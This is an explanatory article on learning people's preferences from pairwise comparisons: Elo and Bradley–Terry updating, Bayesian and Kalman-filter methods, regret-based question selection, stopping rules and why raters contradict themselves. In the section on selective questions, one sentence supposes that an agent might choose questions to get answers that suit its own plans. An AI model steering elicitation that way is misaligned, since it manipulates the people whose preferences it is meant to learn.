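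Plain Elo has no measure of confidence. The next answer moves a film rated 1,500 just as far whether the film is new or has won half of a thousand comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) addresses this with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a bell curve over the parameters of a neural reward model. When an answer arrives, the filter compares it with the model's prediction, moves the parameters to reduce the gap, and narrows the curve. It moves uncertain parameters further than well-established ones, so in effect each parameter has its own K that falls as evidence builds up.

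The filter updates the model using only the newest answer, whereas the usual alternative, an ensemble of reward models, retrains every model on all the answers so far. But a bell curve over all the parameters of a large network would need an enormous table of how they vary together. Zhou and Biyik therefore use some early training to find a few directions in which the parameters tend to move, and update only along those. On simulated control tasks, they report that the method needed no more answers than four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster.

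### Fitting the model to every answer again

Refitting means fitting the scores to all the answers again whenever a new one arrives. For Bradley–Terry scores, this is ordinary logistic regression. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI-written responses to scientific questions, ranks models this way because Elo can be sensitive to the order of the comparisons.

With only a few answers, the fit can fail to settle on final scores. After a ≻ b and b ≻ c, nothing contradicts the ordering a-b-c, so the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart. The loss for each answer is down to 0.007 when the two films are 5 points apart, and it continues to fall without reaching a minimum. Designers prevent this by adding a penalty for large scores, which acts like a prior. If the user then answers c ≻ a, completing a cycle, the scores become equal and the service predicts 50 per cent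 for every pair. The Bayesian model with its 10 per cent error rate would still predict a 61 per cent chance of the user answering a ≻ b again.

The difference is even clearer if the user answers a ≻ b five times in a row. An agent that discards candidates then predicts the same answer next time with certainty, and a refit without a penalty also approaches certainty. The Bayesian model's prediction stops at 90 per cent because it always includes some chance of a wrong click, and Elo with K at 32 reaches only 68 per cent.

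Repeatedly going through all the answers can take too much computation, even though storing them is rarely a problem. Even with just one pass through the data per refit, an agent that refits after every answer has read 5,050 answers, counting repeats, by the time it has collected 100, and about 50 million by the time it has collected 10,000. A single refit also gives no measure of confidence. *SciArena* draws 100 random resamples of its data and refits the model to each one to see how much the scores vary, which multiplies the work by 100.

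When answers contain errors, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* saves computation by training its ensemble for only ten gradient steps after each new answer. These steps use all the comparisons so far and start from where the last update ended, which is enough to estimate which predictions are still uncertain. At the end, the program fits a separate linear model to all the answers to get the final weights. For large reward models, even these short updates usually take too much computation to run after every answer, so developers collect answers in batches.

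### When the order of the answers matters

Suppose the user gives the same three answers in reverse: c ≻ a, then b ≻ c, then a ≻ b. Elo leaves the arthouse film in first place at 1,501.5, whereas the original order left it last at 1,498.5. A Bradley–Terry refit gives all three films equal scores in both cases, because it adds up the losses for all the answers and a sum doesn't depend on the order.

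Three points change the predicted choices by less than one percentage point, which is too little to matter. But the effect grows faster than K. With K at 320, the original order leaves the arthouse film 129 points below its starting rating. The service predicts that the user will choose the biopic over it 76 per cent of the time, even though the user chose the arthouse film the only time they compared the two (a ≻ b).

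Researchers who rank language models disagree about how much the order of answers matters. *am-ELO* (2025) calls Elo "highly sensitive to the order of the data", while *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated AI research, says that order can slightly affect the result. Both can be right, because the effect depends on K and on how close the options are. Suppose a truly beats b 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points. With K at 32, each new answer removes about 9 per cent of the effect of every earlier one, so the last dozen or so answers largely determine the ratings. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two ratings keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 76 points, however long the comparisons go on, so b would be ahead at roughly a third of random stopping points.

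One remedy is to average the ratings over many orders. *Auto-Research Arena* runs its Elo calculation on 4,000 random orders of the same comparisons and reports the mean, and *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested up to 10,000 orders of 1,000 results. For the film cycle, averaging over all six possible orders puts every film back at exactly 1,500. However, averaging requires storing all the answers, and an agent that has stored them could simply refit the model to them. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which evaluates language models in Indian languages, explains that refitting suits that task because a finished language model's abilities don't change, so recent results need no extra weight. A user's tastes may well change, in which case it is useful to give older answers less weight.

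Exact Bayesian updating has no order effects if each answer depends only on the current question and the person's preferences, as Bıyık assumes. The posterior is then the prior multiplied by one probability for each answer, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. In the film table, the last column would be the same for all six orders of the three answers, but the earlier columns would differ. In the reverse order, b-c-a has 69 per cent after two answers, so the service would put the biopic at the top of the list at that point.

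The assumption fails if, for instance, someone who has just chosen two comedies picks a drama for variety. The probability of that answer depends on the earlier ones, so reordering the answers would change what they mean. The assumption also fails if the person's preferences change between answers. The Kalman filter that Zhou and Biyik use can allow for this by adding a little uncertainty before each update. Older answers then count for less, so the order of the answers should affect what the agent infers.

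Approximations cause unintended order effects because the agent simplifies the posterior after each answer and starts the next update from the simplified version. What it discards depends on which answers came first. A particle filter that receives a ≻ b and b ≻ c first is likely to lose b-c-a or c-a-b, and one that receives the answers in reverse is likely to lose a-b-c. The Kalman filter treats the curved response model as a straight line around its current estimate, which depends on the answers so far. An agent can largely avoid the problem by keeping all the answers and approximating only once, as Bıyık's Gaussian process does, but each update then takes longer than the last.

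### How many answers people have had to give

Robot studies give some idea of how much evidence these methods need. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used Bayesian updating to learn the weights for three simulated tasks, with a simulated user giving all the answers. One program saw a demonstration of the task before its first comparison, and another learned only from comparisons. To match what the first program achieved after 10 comparisons, the second needed 30 for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm.

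More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, which is harder to demonstrate well, three gave worse results than one. The researchers explain that several poor demonstrations concentrate the prior in the wrong place, which the comparisons then have to correct. This is the same problem as starting the film service with 95 per cent of the probability on the wrong ordering.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to fix this before the first comparison. Their program draws Metropolis–Hastings samples from the posterior after the demonstrations, fits a bell curve to them, and then adjusts the curve feature by feature. If the demonstrations seem reliable on a feature, such as the distance between a cup of coffee and a laptop, the program keeps its estimate of that feature's weight. If the person seems to have paid a feature too little attention, such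 as the distance to someone nearby, the program discards the estimate and starts again. It also pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In simulation, this did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when there were few comparisons. The benefit depends on sorting the features correctly, since the program discards good evidence if it wrongly treats a feature as neglected.

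Studies with people have used modest numbers of comparisons, but on simple tasks. Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm with one demonstration and 15 comparisons each. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Katz and colleagues asked 15 drivers 100 questions each to learn just four weights. They then used those answers to train a small neural network that added a fifth feature, combining Bayesian updating with a refit. The extra feature improved predictions on 75 further questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent.

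Language models need far more answers, and developers rarely update after each one. Cercola and colleagues trained a small reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and updated it every 200 comparisons. A full Laplace approximation for the roughly 6 million parameters they trained would need a table of about 36 trillion numbers. They applied it only to the last layer, which has around 512 parameters and needs about 262,000 numbers. After 1,400 comparisons, averaged over three runs, their best version predicted 59.7 per cent of the test answers correctly, against 56.1 per cent for standard training. After 3,500 comparisons the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, but these came from a single run.

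Neither model was good, since random guessing would score 50 per cent. The answers also came from another reward model instead of people. The improvement is hard to attribute to the updating itself, because the standard version compared randomly chosen pairs of responses, while the Bayesian version used its uncertainty to choose which pairs to ask about.

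## Choosing the next comparison and deciding when to stop

The comparisons an agent asks for largely determine how soon its model becomes useful. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a robot had to predict a person's preferences with an error of no more than 10 per cent. The robot needed about 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when it picked the ones it expected to be most informative, and 413 when it looked for questions near the point where the person's preference switches from one option to the other.

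The number of questions needed also depends on the agent's task. To recommend one film tonight, the service only has to find the best film, or one nearly as good. It can often do that long before it knows the user's preferences in detail.

### Limiting the worst possible loss

Suppose the service scores films out of ten for humour and suspense. Film x scores (10, 0), film y scores (0, 10) and film z scores (6, 6). The user gives humour a weight of w, which is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the service, and gives suspense the remaining 1 − w. Film x is then worth 10w to the user, y is worth 10(1 − w), and z is worth 6 whatever w is.

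Regret is the value a person loses when the agent picks one option and another would have been better. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define three versions of it. If W is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, and u(a, w) is the value of option a under weight w, they are:

Pairwise max regret: PMR(a, b) = max over w in W of [u(b, w) − u(a, w)]

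Max regret: MR(a) = max over b of PMR(a, b)

Minimax regret: MMR = min over a of MR(a)

The pairwise max regret of option a against option b is the most the person could lose by getting a instead of b. The max regret of a is the most they could lose by getting a instead of any other option. The agent recommends the option with the smallest max regret, and that smallest value is the minimax regret.

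Before any question, w could be anything from 0 to 1. If the service picks x and w turns out to be 0, the user gets a film worth 0 when y was worth 10, so the max regret of x is 10. By symmetry, y also has a max regret of 10. The max regret of z is 4, the lowest of the three, so the service should recommend z.

It then asks the user to compare z with x. The answer z ≻ x means that 10w is at most 6, so w is at most 0.6. This reduces the minimax regret to 2 and changes the recommendation to y, which can now be at most 2 points worse than another film, whereas z could still be 4 points worse than y. If the user then answers z ≻ y, w must be at least 0.4. Film z is now at least as good as the other two for every remaining value of w, so the minimax regret is 0. Because w could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, it's unclear whether the user prefers x or y, but no further answer could improve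 tonight's choice from these three films.

In the general procedure, the agent repeatedly asks a question, removes the weights that don't fit the answer, and recalculates the minimax regret. It stops when the regret falls below a chosen tolerance. One common way to pick the question is the current-solution strategy, in which the person compares the recommended option with the alternative that could beat it by the largest margin. Both questions in the example follow this strategy.

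A small tolerance can save many questions. In *RIGA*, Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023) simulated people who had to choose a set of items from 100, with five criteria and a limit on the total size. With a tolerance of 0, the program asked 43 questions on average, and its final choice was 0.09 per cent worse than the best possible. With a tolerance of 0.3, it asked 14 questions and the gap was 0.21 per cent. Raising the tolerance to 0.7 saved only about one more question and widened the gap to 0.57 per cent. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their strategies with 20 simulated users on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of the strategies cut the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions.

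The guarantee covers only the options that the agent considered. If z leaves the catalogue, the service has to choose between x and y, and the minimax regret goes back up to 2. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the general point that a small regret for one set of options does not show that the agent has learned the person's utilities, and that the bound usually doesn't transfer to another set. An accurate estimate of the weights still applies when the options change.

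### Allowing for wrong answers

This form of minimax regret assumes people answer without error. If any answer might be a mistake, the service can never rule out a weight completely, so the worst-case regret of z stays at 4 no matter how often the user chooses it.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, replace the worst case over weights with an average over the posterior. Their pairwise expected regret is

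PER(a, b) = average over w of max(0, u(b, w) − u(a, w)).

As before, the agent finds the rival with the highest expected regret for each option, recommends the option for which this regret is lowest, and asks the person to compare that option with its rival.

If all values of w are equally probable at first, x has a 40 per cent chance of being better than z, and when it is, the average difference is 2 points. The expected regret of z with respect to x is therefore 0.8. If one answer in ten is wrong, whatever the question, the answers z ≻ x and z ≻ y reduce this regret to 0.31 and raise the probability that z is the best film from 20 to 69 per cent. With error-free answers, that probability would have reached 100 per cent. The expected regret compares z with only one rival at a time. Since either x or y might be better than z, the expected loss compared with the best film is 0.62, twice the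 regret with respect to x alone.

Bourdache and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated problems, again with 100 items and five criteria, and stopped after at most 15 questions. In the hardest version, 24 per cent of the answers were wrong. From the sixth question on, the recommendation was worth at least 95 per cent of the best possible choice in three-quarters of the problems. A method that assumed error-free answers needed fewer questions, but its recommendations were never worth more than 94 per cent of the best possible choice, and were worth 90 per cent or less in three-quarters of the problems. This is good evidence that ignoring errors leads to worse recommendations, though the test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated people made exactly the kind of errors it assumed. Each simulated person also cared about only one of the five criteria, which few real people would.

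For high-stakes decisions, some researchers prefer to keep a worst-case guarantee. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) set limits on how large the errors can be and choose questions for the worst case within those limits. They apply the method to choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The method can also choose all the questions in advance, which suits agencies that have no computer at hand or want to compare different people's answers. However, the researchers advise adapting each question to earlier answers where possible, because this leads to better recommendations.

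### Questions that people can answer

An agent with a posterior can instead choose the question it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. This uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is zero when one candidate set of weights is certain and highest when all candidates are equally probable. A question's information gain is how much its answer lowers the entropy on average. If an error-free answer halves the number of equally probable candidates, the gain is one bit.

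Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that information gain can also be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

Here H is entropy. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be when answering. The best question is therefore one the person would find easy to answer, whatever their preferences, but whose answer the agent can't predict.

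Suppose half the candidates favour one film, half favour the other, and the response model is Bradley–Terry. If the films' scores differ by only 0.1, the person picks their preferred film 52 per cent of the time, and the answer provides about 0.002 bits. If the scores differ by 3, they pick it 95 per cent of the time, and the answer provides 0.72 bits, about 400 times as much, even though the agent is equally unsure of the answer in both cases.

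An earlier method, volume removal, does not account for this difference. It chooses the question expected to remove the most probability from the candidates before Bayes' rule rescales the total to 1. By this measure, no question scores higher than one offering two identical options. Every candidate gives either answer a probability of one half, so the answer halves every candidate's weight and the rescaling restores the previous weights. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal has worked in practice only because programs usually fail to find this useless optimum. Even when the options differ, they can be too similar to tell apart. A household robot learning how fast to move might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because this splits the range from 0 to 10 in half. In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people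 who answered questions about a real robot found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

Designers can also make the questions simpler. Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people struggle to compare options that differ on more than five or six attributes, so most of their questions vary a few attributes and hold the others fixed. These simple comparisons worked well for about the first ten questions, but the program also had to ask some harder questions about complete options to bring the regret to zero. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes an interface that shows only a few attributes of each option and lets the user answer that none of them matters, which helps the agent narrow down which attributes to ask about.

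### Learning only the differences that matter

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, including uncertainty that has no effect on what the agent does. The three films show the problem. Suppose all values of w are equally likely and the user makes no mistakes. The service could begin by asking the user to compare x with y, or x with z.

| | x or y? | x or z? |
|---|---|---|
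| Information gain | 1.00 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average questions needed to find the best film | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that two remaining weights favour the same film | 68% | 73% |
| Highest possible minimax regret after the answer | 1 | 2 |

A service that maximises information gain would ask about x and y, because the answer divides the possible weights exactly in half. But neither answer settles which film is best, so the service always needs another question. If it asks about x and z instead, there is a 40 per cent chance that the user picks x, in which case w is at least 0.6, x is the best film, and the service can stop after one question. However, if the service could ask only one question, asking about x and y would give the better worst-case guarantee, as the last row shows.

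Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) built the method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* around the third row. (An acquisition function is a formula for scoring possible questions.) Designers first choose a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave, such as whether they rank the same options in the same order. The program draws pairs of candidates from the posterior, considers each answer the person might give, and favours questions that would leave the remaining candidates behaving alike on average. Once all the plausible candidates behave the same way, further questions have no value, even if the candidates' weights are very different.

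The researchers tested this in three simulations where the agent learned in one setting and acted in another. The first used artificial options with 15 features, most of which were distributed differently in the second setting. In the second, a program asked about one model of robot arm and then used what it learned to feed a patient with another model. In the third, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. The new method learned faster than information gain in all three, and the researchers report improvements of up to 85 per cent.

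These results support choosing questions with the agent's future task in mind, but the designers have to know that task and pick a suitable measure of behaviour. On the forum comments, one version of the method scored worse than another on the measure that the first was designed to optimise. The researchers leave large neural reward models to future work. Developers who train such models often use the model's uncertainty instead to choose which pairs of responses to ask about.

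### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. Vayanos and colleagues note that preference surveys typically ask about ten questions, to avoid tiring people. This rule lets people know how long the questions will take, but the agent may stop before it has enough information to decide or continue after it does.

Another rule is to stop when the remaining set of utility functions is small enough, as in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026). This makes sense if the agent will reuse the model for options that nobody has listed yet. For a single choice, it can waste the person's time. After the answers z ≻ x and z ≻ y, narrowing the range of w from a width of 0.2 to 0.05 would take at least two more questions, none of which could change the recommendation.

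A regret tolerance suits a single choice better because it measures how much the person could lose, and it needs no prior probabilities. However, a worst-case tolerance may keep the agent asking about very unlikely weights, and the guarantee fails if the person answers a question incorrectly.

In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) allow for mistakes by limiting both the acceptable loss and the probability of a larger one. People state how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the program adds up the probabilities that each rival beats the leading option by more than the acceptable loss, and it stops once the total is within the set limit. The rule is cautious because this total can only overstate the risk.

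In simulations with an acceptable loss of 5 per cent and a permitted risk of 10 per cent, the rule saved between 11 and 36 per cent of the questions the program could ask after its initial set. At most 9.5 per cent of the runs it stopped had a loss above 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this accuracy depends on how well the assumed priors match the way people's preferences and errors arise.

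The film example shows how this rule differs from minimax regret. Suppose the service accepts a loss of one point and a 10 per cent risk of losing more. If one answer in ten is wrong, z ≻ x and z ≻ y leave a 23 per cent risk of losing more than one point, so the service has to keep asking questions. A service that assumed error-free answers would already have stopped. If the user gave both answers again, the risk would fall to about 4 per cent, assuming the repeated answers were independent evidence. They would not be independent if the user was remembering the earlier answers.

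Bıyık and colleagues propose a rule that subtracts a penalty for the effort of answering, such as the time it takes, from each question's information gain. The agent asks the question with the highest result and stops when even that result is negative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested the rule on four simulated tasks and found that it stopped close to the best point. However, the researchers had used 100 simulated users to set the basic penalty at a value where learning had roughly levelled off. With real people, designers would have to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, which depends on what the agent will do with the information.

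If the agent only has to choose from a known list, stopping once the probable loss falls below a set limit seems the most sensible rule, since it allows for mistakes and uses units the person understands. An agent that will face new options needs a rule based on how well it knows the weights, or on how similarly the remaining candidates would behave in the situations it expects.

### How selective questions can mislead

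All these methods use the model to choose questions, so if the model is wrong, the agent may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the user likes films that do one thing very well, and their true ordering is y ≻ x ≻ z. The service asks the user to compare x and z, and the user truthfully picks x. Under the weighted-sum model, this answer means that w must be at least 0.6, so x is also better than y. The minimax regret is then 0, and the service recommends x after a single question. It never asks the user to compare x and y. The user would have picked y, and the two answers together would have contradicted the model, because no weighted sum of these scores can put z last.

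*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studies the bias that arises because adaptively chosen questions are not a representative sample of the choices the model will have to predict. The researchers simulated people choosing between two options. When the assumed preference function was correct, adaptive questioning did nearly as well as the true model. They also simulated people who followed prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities and a stronger response to losses than to gains, while the learning program assumed that they maximised expected utility. They hypothesised that this mismatch would cause active learning bias, and that assuming noisier answers would reduce it. This would be an easy precaution that gives each answer less influence on which questions come next.

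How much adaptive questions help depends partly on how far the model is from the person's actual preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) compared adaptive with random questions on simulated people whose moral choices followed a decision tree that the model could not represent. After 30 comparisons, adaptive questions did about as well as random ones or worse when the options had few features. When the options had many features, one of the two adaptive methods did marginally better. Adaptive questions could still be clearly better when the person's preferences departed only slightly from the model. Asking more questions doesn't always improve the model. In the robot simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a linear reward model stopped improving before it reached the 10 per cent error target, even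 with the best questioning method, while a Gaussian process continued to improve.

An agent can also choose questions for bad reasons, such as to get answers that suit its own plans. Even without that problem, reserving a few questions for random pairs seems wise, including pairs where the model already predicts the answer with high confidence. In the example, one extra question about x and y would have shown that the weighted sum did not fit the user.

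## Finding out why an answer conflicts with the model

The film service's user chose the arthouse film over the biopic (a ≻ b) and the biopic over the comedy (b ≻ c), then chose the comedy over the arthouse film (c ≻ a). Before changing the profile, the service should try to find out why these choices conflict. The user may have clicked on the wrong film, or their tastes may have changed. The service's assumption about how clicks reflect tastes may be wrong. The profile may leave out something that matters to the user, such as who else is watching. Or someone else in the household may have used the account.

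All five causes can produce the same three clicks, but each needs a different repair. The service can usually tell them apart by asking the right follow-up questions.

| Cause | What the answers look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One odd answer that the user doesn't repeat | Ask the same question again |
| Drift | Recent answers agree with each other but not with old ones | Repeat several old questions |
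| A wrong response model | Answers depend on position or wording, or errors don't follow the assumed pattern | Swap the options or reword the question |
| A missing feature or context | The user repeats the odd answer, perhaps only in some situations | Repeat the question in another situation, or add a feature and predict new answers |
| Several people treated as one | Each person is consistent, but they contradict each other | Separate the answers by person |

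### Repeating the question

The easiest test is to ask the user to choose between the comedy and the arthouse film again. In the earlier calculation, where one answer in ten was wrong, the first c ≻ a left the orderings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b tied at 30 per cent. If the user picks the comedy again, a-b-c falls to 5 per cent and the other two rise to 44.5 per cent each. The probability that the user really prefers the comedy to the arthouse film rises from 63 to 94 per cent. If the user picks the arthouse film, the two answers cancel out, and a-b-c returns to the 69 per cent it had before the conflict.

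This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent, and often they aren't. People may remember what they clicked and repeat it to seem consistent. If there is an even chance that the user simply repeats the remembered answer, the second c ≻ a lowers the probability of a-b-c only from 30 to 21 per cent. If the user is certain to repeat it, the probability stays at 30 per cent because the second answer adds no information. A mistake can also have a lasting cause. Someone who has confused the comedy with another film of the same name will make the same mistake every time.

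Designers can reduce the problem by waiting a few days, mixing the repeated question with new ones and changing the layout. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and mixed repeated comparisons with new ones. They also switched the patients between left and right and shuffled the list of facts about them, so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated question.

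In the larger of their two studies, people also saw a window asking them to confirm each choice. They went back to change their answer less than 2 per cent of the time, even on comparisons where their answers differed between sessions far more often. An immediate "Are you sure?" can catch a wrong click, but seems to miss most answers that people would later reverse.

### How often people contradict themselves

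Researchers rarely ask the same person the same question twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported doing so. The few studies that have repeated comparison questions found that people change their answers often enough to matter.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which recurred across sessions. When nearly everyone agreed on a comparison, the 52 people in the main analysis gave their own most common answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three comparisons that divided the group, they gave it 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six repeated comparisons.

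*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

Chatbot responses seem at least as hard to judge consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". These figures are rough because only ten people took part.

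The chatbot figure looks much worse than the kidney figures partly because the studies measure different things. Someone who gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time will match their earlier answer only 68 per cent of the time, because either answer might be the unusual one. The chatbot result therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 20 per cent, the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found. The true rate may be lower, since some of the mismatches could come from people who answered "about the same" the second time. With a 20 per cent error rate, the second c ≻ a in the film example would leave a-b-c at 10 per cent instead of 5.

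Most of these reversals probably happen because the options are close, not because people click carelessly. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people were more consistent when the model put the two patients' scores further apart. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one comparison. A reversal between two nearly equal films does the user little harm, whichever answer the service uses. The film cycle deserves more attention because the profile ranked the arthouse film at the top and the comedy at the bottom, and a slip should be least likely between films that far apart.

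Sometimes the person has no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Asking the question more times would not uncover a true score. The researchers classified 25 of 44 such cases as having no real preference behind them, but they had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so this can't show how common the problem is.

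A developer who discards inconsistent people's answers to remove noise can also change what the system counts as harmful. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the difference between the two halves may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, but removing raters changes the verdicts whatever the cause.

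Repeated questions are still a good check on paid annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares them with the more common method of checking answers against an expert's. In its analysis, checking annotators against their own earlier answers was the better test over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when the options were close. An annotator may disagree with an expert because their preferences differ, and comparing the annotator's own answers rules out that explanation.

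### Telling drift from slips

Suppose the user has developed a taste for comedies since the first two answers, so that their ordering is now c-a-b. If the service asks again, they will repeat c ≻ a and reverse their old answer about the biopic and the comedy. One reversal isn't enough to establish drift, because the old click might have been the mistake. But if one answer in ten is wrong, mistakes alone should make a repeated answer differ from the original only 18 per cent of the time. The chance that four old answers that favoured other films over comedies would all reverse this way is about one in a thousand.

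If the service mistakes drift in a user's taste for slips, the old answers outweigh the new ones. A user who chose the arthouse film over the comedy ten times last year would have to choose the comedy ten times to bring the odds back to even. If the service mistakes a slip for drift, it discards good evidence because of one wrong click. How much to discount old answers after drift is a separate problem.

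With a larger set of answers, the service can check for drift without repeating every question. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 randomly generated comparisons. Slips make individual answers unstable but should leave the overall pattern much the same, whereas drift should make later models disagree with earlier ones. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

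Some people had unstable answers but stable models, which fits slips better than drift. Others gave stable answers to the six repeated questions while their models changed. The largest group, 153 people, was unstable on both measures. For this group, models trained on one session made more errors the later the questions came, in three of the four sessions tested. The researchers divided people at the median on each measure, so the group sizes don't measure how common drift is.

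Models trained on different sessions can also differ when the person's preferences haven't changed, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine those preferences exactly. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated people who each followed a fixed rule without mistakes. Models trained on different sessions of their answers matched on about 89 per cent of comparisons. The figure for real people was 80 to 83 per cent, depending on the type of model. More than half of the apparent change would therefore have occurred without any drift in preferences, and mistakes in answering must account for some of the rest. A service whose March model differs from its February model should run the same check before concluding that the user has changed.

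Even when the change is real, choices alone don't explain it. Many people in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would favor their earlier answers. The researchers conclude that people would have to give their reasons as well as their choices. That seems right, though people's accounts of their reasons can also be unreliable.

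### When the response model is wrong

A response model can be wrong about which errors people make or how often they make them. One sign is that answers depend on something irrelevant to the person's preferences. If the service places films on the left or right at random, a user who favours neither side will click the left-hand film about half the time over many questions. A user who clicks it 65 per cent of the time has a habit of choosing the left, which the model should include. The designers can estimate this habit as a separate term in the response model and leave it out when they recommend films.

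To identify this habit, the service needs to look for the pattern across many questions. Repeating one question with the sides swapped isn't enough. If the user clicked the comedy because it was on the left, they may now click the arthouse film for the same reason, and the first answer will look like a slip.

The effect of wording needs a similar test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which the same person had rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of them, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a more technical wording of the request at 0. These were ratings of single prompts, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to comparisons, but developers can still put the same choice to a person in two wordings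 and see whether the answer changes.

The service can also check its assumptions about the user's errors. In the kidney studies, people reversed close choices more often than obvious ones, which contradicts a fixed error rate. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that pattern, but its probabilities can still be wrong. If it gives the user a 95 per cent chance of choosing one film, and the user chooses it only seven times out of ten when the question is repeated, the service is too confident in either the films' scores or the user's care in answering.

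If the service mistakes a habit for a taste, more answers only make it more certain of the mistake.

Consistency tests don't detect when people interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may understand "helpful" as informative while another understands it as emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own definition consistently, so they will pass every test that repeats a question. To find these differences, developers have to compare how different groups respond to the same items or interview people about what they thought the question meant.

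### Features that the model lacks

A user may choose several comedies because they are suitable for children, while the service scores films only on humour and suspense. If the service treats these choices as mistakes, it will never learn what the user wants. If it treats them as evidence that the user likes humour, it will give humour more weight and recommend comedies that aren't suitable for children.

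Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot a way to detect this. An ordinary Bayesian robot works out which of its candidate objectives best explains what a person did. Theirs also estimates how well any of them explains it. If C(x, θ) is the cost of a movement x under feature weights θ, the response model is

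P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x, θ)) / sum over possible movements y of exp(−β C(y, θ)).

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which is zero for random choices and rises as choices become more reliable. Designers usually set β in advance, but this robot updates a joint posterior over θ and β. The researchers fix the overall size of the weights so that values of β are comparable.

They illustrated the method with a robot arm that moved cups from a shelf to a table. Its candidate objectives combined three features: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. From a computer-generated demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot assigned a high probability to the correct weights and inferred a high β. When a person demonstrated the same thing less precisely, the robot still found the correct weights, but with a lower β. The researchers then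 generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

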